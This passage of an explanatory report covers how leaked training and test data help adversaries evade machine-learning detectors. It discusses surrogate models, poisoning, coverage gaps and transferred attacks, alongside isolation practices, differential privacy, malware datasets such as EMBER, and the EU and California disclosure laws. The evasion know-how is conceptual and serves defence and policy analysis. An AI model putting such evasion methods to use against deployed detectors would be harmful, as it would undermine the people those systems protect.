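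The sceptics' best point may be that adversaries have easier options than studying exposed data. A driver can hide a truck in a barn, for example. Adversaries will study a detector's training photographs only if they expect to gain more than they would from such methods, and most have probably never needed to.

### What a lack of reports can prove

Someone worried about exposed data could reply that attacks of this type are hard to see. Preparing one offline leaves little trace, and MITRE describes such preparation as difficult to mitigate. The attack itself may also go unnoticed. Fraud leaves missing money for an investigator to find, but when a detector misses a truck, the crew doesn't know the truck was there. Even if they find out later, they can't easily tell whether the driver had studied the training data or was lucky. An air force that did work it out might keep the attack secret.

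This makes a lack of reports weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A short calculation shows how weak. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking for reports, that someone has used a particular leaked dataset for an attack. Let $d$ be the probability that the public would have heard about such an attack. If a thorough search finds no report, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

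Suppose $p$ is 20%. If nine out of ten attacks would become public, finding no report lowers the probability to about 2%. If one in ten would, it lowers the probability only to about 18%.

However, a lack of reports never raises the probability of an attack above the initial estimate. Secrecy can explain why there are no reports, but it isn't evidence that attacks have happened. An air force that initially thought an attack unlikely should still think so after learning that such attacks are hard to detect. Secrecy does justify acting before there is a confirmed case if the potential damage is serious and the precautions are cheap.

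An air force that suspects a leak could also look for better evidence by tracking when enemy trucks move. Suppose 1% of them used to move in rain at dusk, conditions the leaked photographs hardly cover, and radar or ground observers later find 20% moving then. The drivers may have learned what the photographs lack. They may also have learned that those conditions are safer by losing trucks in good weather, so the air force would have to check whether the change began before the drivers had time to learn from their losses.

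## Which isolation practices help, and what does each one stop?

It is easier to keep the detector's photographs from leaking than to tell from truck movements whether they have leaked. But no single practice blocks every way data can leak.

### Separation and least access

The National Academies committee advised developers to isolate the model, the test data and the testing tools throughout development. The testing tools, which are easy to overlook, may include scripts that search for failures and logs of the failures they found. Someone who copied all of this could continue the developers' search for weaknesses from where they stopped.

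The committee also recommended keeping training and test sets off operational networks, the ones that working systems use. An attacker then can't get the photographs by breaking into the aircraft's ground station, or reach the detector by breaking into the photograph store. This separation doesn't protect copies held elsewhere, such as at a supplier. The committee acknowledged that it also makes it harder to retrain quickly on data from the field.

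Its other main advice was least privilege, which means giving each person and each program only the access they need. Suppose that 200 people have a copy of the photographs, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing it to an intruder. If these losses are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

With 20 copies, it is about 10%. The committee also warned against granting access to stored data through reusable tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The link that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data had this flaw.

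Giving each contractor only part of the data does little to hide how common the main conditions are if the parts are chosen at random. An intruder who stole a random tenth of the 40,000 training photographs could estimate the share taken in rain to within about 0.7 percentage points. Dividing the photographs by condition would help more, because an intruder who stole only the rain photographs couldn't tell that there were none of snow.

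Developers also have to protect the documentation for their datasets and models. The US Department of Defense recommends data cards, which summarise where a dataset came from and how developers processed it, and model cards, which include a model's known shortcomings. Testers use these documents to decide where to look for problems, and an adversary could do the same. If a data card states that all flights took place between May and September, an adversary can infer that the dataset lacks snow without seeing any of the photographs.

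### Four datasets in the US military's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It distinguishes four types of dataset:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
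| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model performs in operational use | Testers only |

Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. This set may come from the same population as the training data, so it may also lack snow. The independent test dataset must share no items with the other three datasets, and it must represent operational conditions. It must include familiar kinds of examples and new ones, which for the vehicle detector should include snow. It should also grow more comprehensive over time.

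Banning shared items between the training and test sets doesn't guarantee an independent test. Two video frames taken a second apart count as different items, but a detector trained on one will do well on the other. Testers who want an independent result would have to take the training and test photographs on different flights.

Each programme's manager must work with the testing organisations to set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets. The testing organisations, in coordination with this agent, must withhold the test data and reserve it for independent testing. The manual's glossary doesn't define "trusted agent", and the rules don't specify whether the agent must be independent of the developer.

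These rules explicitly bar only the developers from seeing the independent test data. Protection from adversaries depends mostly on a general requirement that test data be secure, which appears in the same sentence as requirements that it be visible, accessible and linked. Testers have the independent tests and also receive the training data and the model's technical specifications. An intruder might therefore find more by breaking into a testing organisation than by breaking into the developer.

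The manual requires live-fire tests, which examine a system's lethality and how well it survives attack, to cover evasion, poisoning and extraction. (The Department of Defense defines extraction loosely, as retrieving information from data with AI techniques.) The manual doesn't require a test in which the attackers start with a stolen copy of the training data, although testers who already have that data could easily add one.

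The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because test procedures for them are not mature enough. A chatbot's safety tests therefore fall outside these rules. The manual appears to be still in force. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed it with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no changes. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its newer name.)

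### Hiding tests from developers and from adversaries

Secrecy from developers prevents benchmark contamination and so protects the score. Secrecy from adversaries protects the system in use.

Keeping the test data from developers also protects a little against adversaries. It leaves fewer copies that someone could steal, and an accurate score makes the air force more likely to notice a weakness and fix it before anyone exploits it. But a test kept secret from developers can still be on a server that an adversary has broken into.

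The strictest way to hide a test from developers is for the evaluator to run it. In the face recognition evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with images that it doesn't release, then gives them the results. This goes further than the image-recognition contests that published their test images and withheld only the labels.

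MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes practice prompts for its safety benchmark AILuminate and keeps the official test prompts hidden. Hiding prompts is harder than hiding face images if the model runs on its developer's servers, because testers have to send the prompts there and the developer could record them. The practice prompts also have to resemble the hidden ones to be useful, so an adversary can read them to learn roughly what the hidden test covers.

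Evaluators can also reveal weaknesses through their results. If a testing organisation published the vehicle detector's score for each type of weather, a truck driver could choose to travel in the weather where it scores worst. The developers need that breakdown to improve the detector, but the public doesn't.

Replacing test items limits how long a leak stays useful. If testers replace the oldest fifth of the test set every year, a stolen copy covers 40% of the current test after three years and none of it after five. Adding items without removing any doesn't set this limit, because the stolen items stay in the test.

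Replacing test items mainly protects the score, because developers who got hold of an old test can't use it to prepare for a new one. But a detector already in service doesn't change when testers replace their photographs, so any weakness an adversary found with the old ones is still there. New items help the system only if they reveal a weakness and the developers fix it.

### Does official guidance cover reading?

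Government advice on AI data covers tampering more thoroughly than unauthorized reading. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It concentrates on three risks, which don't include theft of unaltered data: unreliable data suppliers, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data.

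Several of its general recommendations still make the data harder for an attacker to read. The agencies advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity, restrict access, and encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encryption protects the photographs on a stolen backup drive unless the thief also has the key. It doesn't stop someone who logs in with a developer's password, and it may not stop malicious software on a developer's computer that can read whatever the developer can. The agencies also recommend erasing drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

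Data masking, another recommended practice, protects people more than systems. It replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones but keeps the overall distribution of values. A hospital can use it to hide patients' identities, but an intruder can still see the distribution, which they need to fool the model. If 95% of the patients in the original records are over 60, the same is true of the masked records, so the intruder can see that the model has hardly learned from younger people.

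Federated learning limits a single break-in to one site's data. Each site trains on its own data and sends the results to a central model, so the full dataset is never in one place. If the sites hold similar data, though, one site's share might be enough for an intruder to train a good surrogate.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) includes among the threats to AI development an attacker who gains access to training data and uses it to create a substitute model. This matches the surrogate attack at least as far as building the surrogate. The department also instructs its organisations to protect the confidentiality of training data as well as its integrity.

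The guide is much less specific about what to do. It recommends controlling configurations, checking identities, encrypting, and monitoring to ensure models train on the correct data. That monitoring would catch tampering but not copying. A long list of security controls names least privilege, separation of duties and monitoring for information disclosure, but doesn't explain them. The guide also mentions cutting a training environment off from other networks, but the reason it gives is to avoid disrupting powerful computers.

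Three of its other points help against exposure. Suppliers have to meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system, which matters because many leaks happen at suppliers. Organisations should consider whether a collection of data is more sensitive than its individual items, as with the truck photographs, which show what is missing only when seen as a set. When the department retires a system, it should destroy the test results as well as the data and the model.

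None of this guarantees that a particular system is well protected. The Department of Defense describes the guide as best practice, lets organisations choose the measures that suit them, and doesn't apply it to systems already in operation.

### Records that reveal a leak

Marked records can sometimes reveal that data has been copied, which hashes can't do. The department's list of controls includes "tainting", which means planting something in the data that will show if the data has left the organisation. For the vehicle detector, this could be a photograph of a scene that exists nowhere else. If that photograph appears on a hackers' forum, the air force knows that someone has leaked the collection.

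Markers can also show which recipient lost the data. Suppose the air force makes two slightly different versions of each of ten photographs and gives each recipient a different combination. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so it can tell up to 1,024 recipients apart. Two recipients who compared their copies could find some of the marked photographs and remove them, so using more than ten is safer.

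A similar method can show whether someone has trained a model on the data. The owner makes two equally plausible versions of 20 records, puts one of each pair into the dataset at random, and keeps the other secret. A model that has never seen the dataset should do better on the included version about half the time. The chance of it doing so for at least 18 of the 20 pairs is

$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

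so that result would be strong evidence of a leak, assuming that the pairs are independent.

Checking a model for markers could work when a rival trains a public model on stolen data, as people feared after the Mercor breach. It is much less useful against an intruder who keeps the files and the surrogate model on a private computer. A planted password or web link that raises an alarm when used has a better chance of catching that intruder, but a careful one will work offline and not use it. Finding no markers therefore doesn't show that the data is safe.

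### Differential privacy

Someone who can query or inspect a model may be able to extract some of its training data. Differential privacy limits this by ensuring that no single record affects the trained model very much. Let $T$ and $T'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

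$$\Pr[M(T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(T') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The other number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If $\delta$ is zero and an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain photograph was in the training set, studying the model can raise this to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon = 8$. The second figure is hardly a limit, though actual attacks usually achieve much less than the formula allows.

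Developers usually do this by changing how the model learns. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each training example would change the parameters, reduces any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of individual examples but makes it harder for the model to learn from them.

The NSA and its partners note that this protection can reduce accuracy, without giving figures. Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that an image classifier trained from scratch with $\varepsilon = 8$ reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

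Differential privacy can also make coverage gaps worse. Take the four training photographs that show a truck in rain, at dusk and from a low angle. If $\delta$ is zero, removing all four can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{4\varepsilon}$. Suppose that a detector trained without them has a 10% chance of finding the truck in a new scene of this kind. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including them can raise that chance to at most

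$$e^{0.4} \times 10\% \approx 15\%$$

so the detector can't learn much about such scenes from these photographs. Developers would need many more examples of each rare condition.

Differential privacy also leaves the main patterns in the data intact. Its guarantee covers single records, and developers want the model to learn patterns that thousands of records share. If nearly all the trucks stand on dirt tracks, a differentially private detector can still learn to look for dirt tracks, and an adversary with access to the detector can still discover this. Differential privacy also doesn't help if an adversary steals a copy of the files. It is therefore most useful when developers release a model but want to keep its training data secret.

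### The practices compared

| Practice | What it helps to stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data off operational networks | A break-in at one place exposing both the data and the working system | Suppliers, laptops and public datasets |
| Least access | Leaks through people and programs that don't need the data | Anyone who takes over an account that does |
| Encryption and secure deletion | Reading stolen or discarded drives | Malicious software and stolen passwords |
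| Hashes and signatures | Undetected tampering | All copying |
| Hiding tests from developers | Inflated scores | An adversary who breaks into the testers' server |
| Tests run by the evaluator | Developers copying the test, if it runs on the evaluator's computers | A breach at the evaluator, and revealing results |
| Replacing test items | Long-term use of a leaked test to inflate scores | Weaknesses in systems already in service |
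| Marked records | Leaks going unnoticed when the data reappears | Adversaries who use the data in private |
| Differential privacy | Extraction of individual records from a model | Stolen files, shortcuts and coverage gaps |

The practices in the rows on networks, access and encryption matter most against an intruder who wants to hide a truck, because they make it harder to get the photographs.

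### After a leak

The developers should first work out what the intruder has. Photographs alone are less useful to an intruder than photographs with the detector's answers, and a test plan or data card may reveal more than either. If the logs don't show what the intruder copied, the safest assumption is that the intruder copied everything. The developers should also check the hashes for signs of tampering.

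The air force can then measure the damage by attacking its own detector. One team gets exactly what leaked, trains surrogate models on it and prepares altered photographs without access to the detector. A second team does the same with the best similar photographs it can collect from outside. The organisers run both sets through the real detector. If 90 of the first team's 200 attempts succeed and 60 of the second team's 200 do, the leak has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. If the two rates are almost the same, the detector may still be easy to fool, but the leak isn't the main reason.

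Both teams should also look for coverage gaps and test their best ideas on real trucks, because what works on image files may not work in the field. A third team with full access to the detector could estimate how much worse an attack might get.

Retraining on new photographs is the obvious next step, but new photographs alone probably won't stop attacks built on the old ones. In the linear example, the intruder's surrogate led to a change of $(-0.2, +0.2, -0.2)$. Suppose that retraining moves the detector's weights from $(2, -1, 1)$ to $(1.5, -1.2, 0.8)$, and that the truck still scores 0.6 before the attack. The same change now lowers the score by

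$$0.2 \times (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 0.7$$

and the detector still misses the truck. All three weights changed, but their signs stayed the same.

Experiments by Demontis and colleagues and by Richards and colleagues support this, since attacks transferred even when the surrogate and the victim shared no training images. Replacing the photographs may still help somewhat, but nobody has measured how much for a system like the vehicle detector.

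Changing the model's design as well may help more, judging by Alecci and colleagues' tests. But it isn't reliable protection on its own, since Nie and colleagues fooled commercial models whose design they didn't know.

Some direct evidence supports adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary digit-recognition network, which misclassified 89.4% of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified only 19.6% of the same attacks. However, this was a simple one-step attack on small images, and hardened models did less well on photographs in experiments by Mądry and colleagues and by Richards and colleagues.

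Retraining is most likely to work when developers know which weaknesses to fix. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered after retraining on messages that included examples of the attack. The air force's own teams can supply such examples before an enemy does and list the conditions that need more photographs. The new data has to be better protected than the old, or the intruder will copy it too.

The air force may need something else to rely on until the new detector is ready. The National Academies committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which presumably means models held back until a war so that adversaries can't study them. A reserve detector would help after this leak only if its developers had trained it on different photographs and stored them elsewhere. Without such a reserve, the crew can use a second sensor or stop trusting the detector in the conditions where the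 teams found it weakest.

The retrained detector then needs new tests, including some on independent photographs that weren't in the leak. The US Department of Defense advises testing average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test plans check selected conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, but a detector might find a truck from 1,000 and 2,000 metres and miss it from 1,500. The department recommends looking for such failures with adversarial searches, in which each result determines what to try next. These searches usually need a realistic simulation, because flying thousands of sorties to test one camouflage pattern is impractical.

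The new design should be tested against new attacks as well as old ones, because the Go programs that had learned to resist known attacks still lost to newly trained adversaries. The team with the leaked photographs should train new surrogates, using what an intruder could know about the new design, and use them to develop new attacks. If too many of those attacks succeed, the air force should keep the limits on when crews may rely on the detector.

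## Should training and test data be kept secret?

These precautions assume that training and test data should be secret. That seems obvious for an air force's vehicle detector, but security companies have published data for training malware detectors, knowing that criminals could download it too. Laws in the European Union and California also require many AI developers to publish a description of their training data.

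### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is most valuable when exact data would help an attacker most, as with a detector whose infrared sensor only the air force owns. A cautious adversary who has one attempt and no photographs may decide not to attack.

Secrecy can also delay an attack. Suppose the air force replaces the sensor every three years, and an adversary needs two years to obtain a similar one and collect photographs with it. The adversary then has one year left to attack, but would have almost three if the data leaked in the first month.

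Publication is also irreversible. An air force can keep its photographs secret now and publish them next year, but once it publishes them, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. Nobody has measured how much the exact data helps an attacker against a specialised system like this one, so an air force that published would be making a permanent choice with little evidence.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. Elon Musk's company xAI described its training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument is about trade secrets and would hold even if nobody tried to fool xAI's models. Security companies have a reason closer to the air force's. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) lists "hiding defender capabilities from attackers" and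 protecting customers' privacy among the barriers to publishing data in its field.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. Cryptographers now state the best known of these, Kerckhoffs's principle, as the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another requirement was that users be able to change the key whenever they like.

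A dataset makes a very poor secret key because it is hard to replace once exposed. A computer can generate a new 128-bit cipher key in an instant, but replacing the detector's 40,000 training photographs takes new flights and months of labelling. A stolen key also can't decrypt messages encrypted with its replacement, whereas attacks built on the old photographs may still work after the detector is retrained.

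A partial leak of data also helps an attacker more than a partial leak of a key. A random half of the photographs contains nearly all the patterns in the full set, while an attacker who learns half the bits of a 128-bit key still has $2^{64}$ possibilities to try, or about 18 billion billion.

Following Kerckhoffs, the developers should therefore treat the data as part of the system and assume that the enemy will get it. Cryptographers have ciphers believed to meet this standard, but nobody knows how to build an image classifier that does. Even the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's collection was vulnerable to barely visible changes. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out using almost any image classifier where someone might try to fool it.

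The principle warns against depending on secrecy, but it doesn't require anyone to publish. The US National Security Agency kept its Skipjack cipher classified until 1998. Outside cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, but they did not break the full cipher. Secrecy had been an extra layer of protection, although it had also hidden how small the safety margin was.

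An air force can likewise measure how often a team with the training data fools its detector, decide whether that rate would be acceptable, and then keep the data secret anyway. Whether the secrecy is worthwhile depends on what outsiders would have found in the data.

### What outsiders find

Adobe's Malware Classifier, a free tool, classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless using only seven features, such as the number of sections in the file. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, and never released either set. Other researchers suspected that most of the harmless files came from Windows itself. If so, the tool may have learned the shortcut of separating Windows's own files from everything else.

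In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) tested the tool on their own large, open test set. It wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless files and missed 8% of the malicious ones. This fits the suspected shortcut, but they note that the cause may instead be outdated training data. Anyone with the training files could have checked for the shortcut by counting how many came from Windows.

In this case, secrecy did little to stop attackers, who could download the tool and test their malware on it as often as they liked. The secrecy mostly kept users from learning why the tool raised so many false alarms.

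Secrecy also makes claims hard to compare. PE-Miner, an earlier malware detector, was designed to catch over 99% of malware with less than 1% false alarms. Its developers never published their 1,447 harmless files and kept many of the detector's features secret, some under a non-disclosure agreement. Anderson and Roth observe that many papers cite PE-Miner as a pioneer, but that nobody has been able to do a real comparison with it.

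Some problems in the data harm people directly. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The public knows about it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. (Both writers support California's disclosure law.)

A rough calculation shows when this kind of scrutiny outweighs the risk. Take the earlier example in which a team with the leaked photographs fools the detector 45% of the time and a team with similar ones 30%. Let $q$ be the chance that secret data leaks anyway. Let $f$ be the share of successful attacks that developers could prevent by fixing what outsiders find in published data. Publishing gives the lower success rate if

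$$0.45\,(1-f) < 0.30\,(1-q) + 0.45\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad f > \frac{1-q}{3}$$

The outsiders' findings would have to prevent a third of the attacks if the data were certain to stay secret, but only a sixth if there were a 50% chance of a leak.

Few outsiders would study infrared photographs of trucks for free, so $f$ is probably small for the vehicle detector. It could be much larger for a dataset that hundreds of researchers use. The formula assumes that the developers fix each weakness before anyone exploits it, which makes publishing look better than it is.

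### The EMBER malware data

EMBER is a good example of a security dataset that its makers chose to publish. In 2018, Anderson and Roth of the security company Endgame released data on 1.1 million Windows programs. For each program, they gave a hash, the month it first appeared and a list of features, such as which system functions it calls. They labelled most of the programs as malicious or harmless and included a trained model.

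Anderson and Roth left the programs themselves out of the Ember dataset, mainly for legal reasons. Copyright protects many harmless programs, and VirusTotal, the service that scanned the files with dozens of antivirus products, doesn't let its customers pass files on. They also worried about giving malware to people who might not handle it safely. Preventing evasion wasn't among their reasons, and they listed research on attacks and defences as an intended use. Endgame's *Introducing Ember* recommended the model as a target for studying how attackers get past antivirus software.

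Endgame defended this choice the following year in *Why we release our security research*, published a week after OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-2. The company conceded that EMBER "could be misused" and that giving an adversary the design of a modern malware detector "certainly can aid an attacker", but thought it more important for defenders to understand the weaknesses of such models. It also argued that attackers have much easier and cheaper ways to get past security software.

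Endgame held back the model in its own product, MalwareScore, which was separate from the EMBER model, and warned customers not to use the EMBER model as their antivirus software. This protects the product only partly, because attacks on one model could transfer to the other. Endgame's researchers had built a tool that learned to disguise malware so that a model they called a "likeness" of commercial products would miss it. They expected that criminals would need a lot of effort to make such an attack work on the real products.

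Sophos (2020), another security company, went further with a dataset called SOREL-20M. It contains 10 million actual malware files, disabled so they wouldn't run, and features of about 10 million harmless files. The company admitted that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the malware or reuse parts of it, but pointed out that malware is easier to get elsewhere. This is a good answer to the worry that criminals will reuse the malware, but it hardly addresses the risk that they will train a surrogate on the data and use it to disguise new malware.

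EMBER's makers helped produce a successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024, including Android apps and PDF documents. The researchers again withheld the files but published code that downloads them for anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal.

The new release includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The table shows how a classifier trained on the new data scored on these files and on two other groups of malware. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

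| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Harmless files | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 303,000 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 303,000 | 0.572 |

This score falls when malicious files are rare, even if the detector is no worse, so the first row isn't comparable with the others. But scores were much lower on the challenge set than on the new families, even though the challenge set contained more malicious files. Ordinary test scores had not shown this serious weakness, and anyone can now measure whether a new detector does better.

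A list of files that at first fooled every product might also help a criminal, but only to a limited extent. A file was listed only if at least five products recognised it as malicious a month or more later, and the files were about six months old or more when the paper came out. The tricks that hid them could still work on new malware.

Joyce and colleagues report over 600 citations of the original EMBER paper. In a brief survey of the citing papers, which they sorted with the help of a language model, 36.2% were about defence and 18.1% about attacks. Among published work, the balance looks favourable, especially as published attacks can also help defenders. The survey doesn't measure how many criminals have used the data, because criminals don't publish papers.

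### The conflict inside one institution

Even an organisation that wants secrecy has to share data internally. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for test data to be accessible and secure, with some of it withheld from developers. It also calls for contracts to give testers access to the developer's computing environment, training data, model parameters and training settings.

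The testers have good reasons to ask for so much. One measure the manual suggests for judging a test is how much the test data differs from the training data, and calculating that requires both datasets. Test plans must also describe how the datasets relate to each other, for example in how well they cover the expected conditions of use. A good plan, like a data card, could therefore reveal coverage gaps to anyone who stole it.

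Testers could do some of this work without holding the training photographs. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their data with a hash that gives similar files similar values. If the developers sent such hashes of their training photographs, testers could look for test photographs that were too similar to the training ones. They would still need more information to find out whether the training data included snow.

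Secrecy between organisations can also create weaknesses. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that the department may have sensitive data that would help to train a model but be unable to share it for security reasons. For example, if the only photographs of trucks in snow are classified and the developer's staff aren't cleared to see them, the detector must be trained without them. It may then miss trucks in snow, which an adversary could exploit by operating in winter.

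### Between open and secret

Developers can let outsiders study data without giving them a copy. England's OpenSAFELY platform does this with patients' medical records. Researchers write their analysis using made-up records, the platform runs it on the real ones, and staff check the results before releasing them. An air force could let university researchers look for shortcuts in its photographs the same way.

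This arrangement protects patients well because researchers can publish the useful overall pattern without revealing the sensitive individual records. With the vehicle photographs, the overall pattern is sensitive too. An adversary who read in a paper that nearly all the trucks stand on dirt tracks would know what to avoid, even if the photographs stayed secret. The researchers would have to report to the developers first and publish only after a fix, if at all. Other scientists could check the results only if they had access to the same platform.

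Another option is to publish old data and keep current data secret. Sophos argued that the malware it published had been circulating for some time and would probably try to contact servers that no longer existed. Old malware samples also lose much of their value to attackers because malware changes quickly. Photographs of trucks stay useful for longer, and a ten-year-old one may still be in the training set of a detector flying today. The air force should wait to publish its photographs, however old they are, until it has retired every model trained on them.

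Publishing features instead of files, as EMBER does, solves some legal and privacy problems, but the Kaspersky exercise suggests that it may do little to stop evasion.

A developer can also publish only a summary of the data, and this is the option that lawmakers have chosen.

### What the disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems available to the public there, including free ones, and Civil Code section 3111 lists 12 topics that developers must address.

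| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily used websites; more general descriptions of private data | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a "high-level summary" |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, which may be in ranges |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
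| Trade secrets | The summary must take them into account | No specific protection |
| Military and security uses | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Exempts military, defence and national security systems available only to a federal entity, and systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity |

California also exempts systems that do nothing except operate aircraft in the national airspace.

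The European duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

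xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the arguments. xAI claims that the law violates its freedom of speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it argues, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it asks only for general facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

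A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI in March 2026, and the company appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose was still in force.

### Would a summary help an adversary?

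A summary as general as OpenAI's California disclosure would hardly help anyone find a jailbreak for a large chatbot. The disclosure groups the data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. An adversary can't use it to count words or find missing conditions, and can learn far more by asking the chatbot questions.

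The risk is greater for a narrow system trained mainly on one public dataset, because naming that dataset reveals nearly all the training data. To avoid this, the developer could add private examples of conditions that the public dataset lacks, which would also improve the system.

The European list of websites may be more useful for poisoning than for evasion, because it shows an attacker where to plant text that the developers might collect next time. It can't show which requests a model will fail to refuse.

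The vehicle detector falls outside both laws because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative one. A generative system built for an air force would be exempt in California only if nobody outside the federal government could use it. If the developer also sold it to farmers, the developer would have to publish when it collected the photographs, and someone might notice from the dates that collection had stopped before winter.
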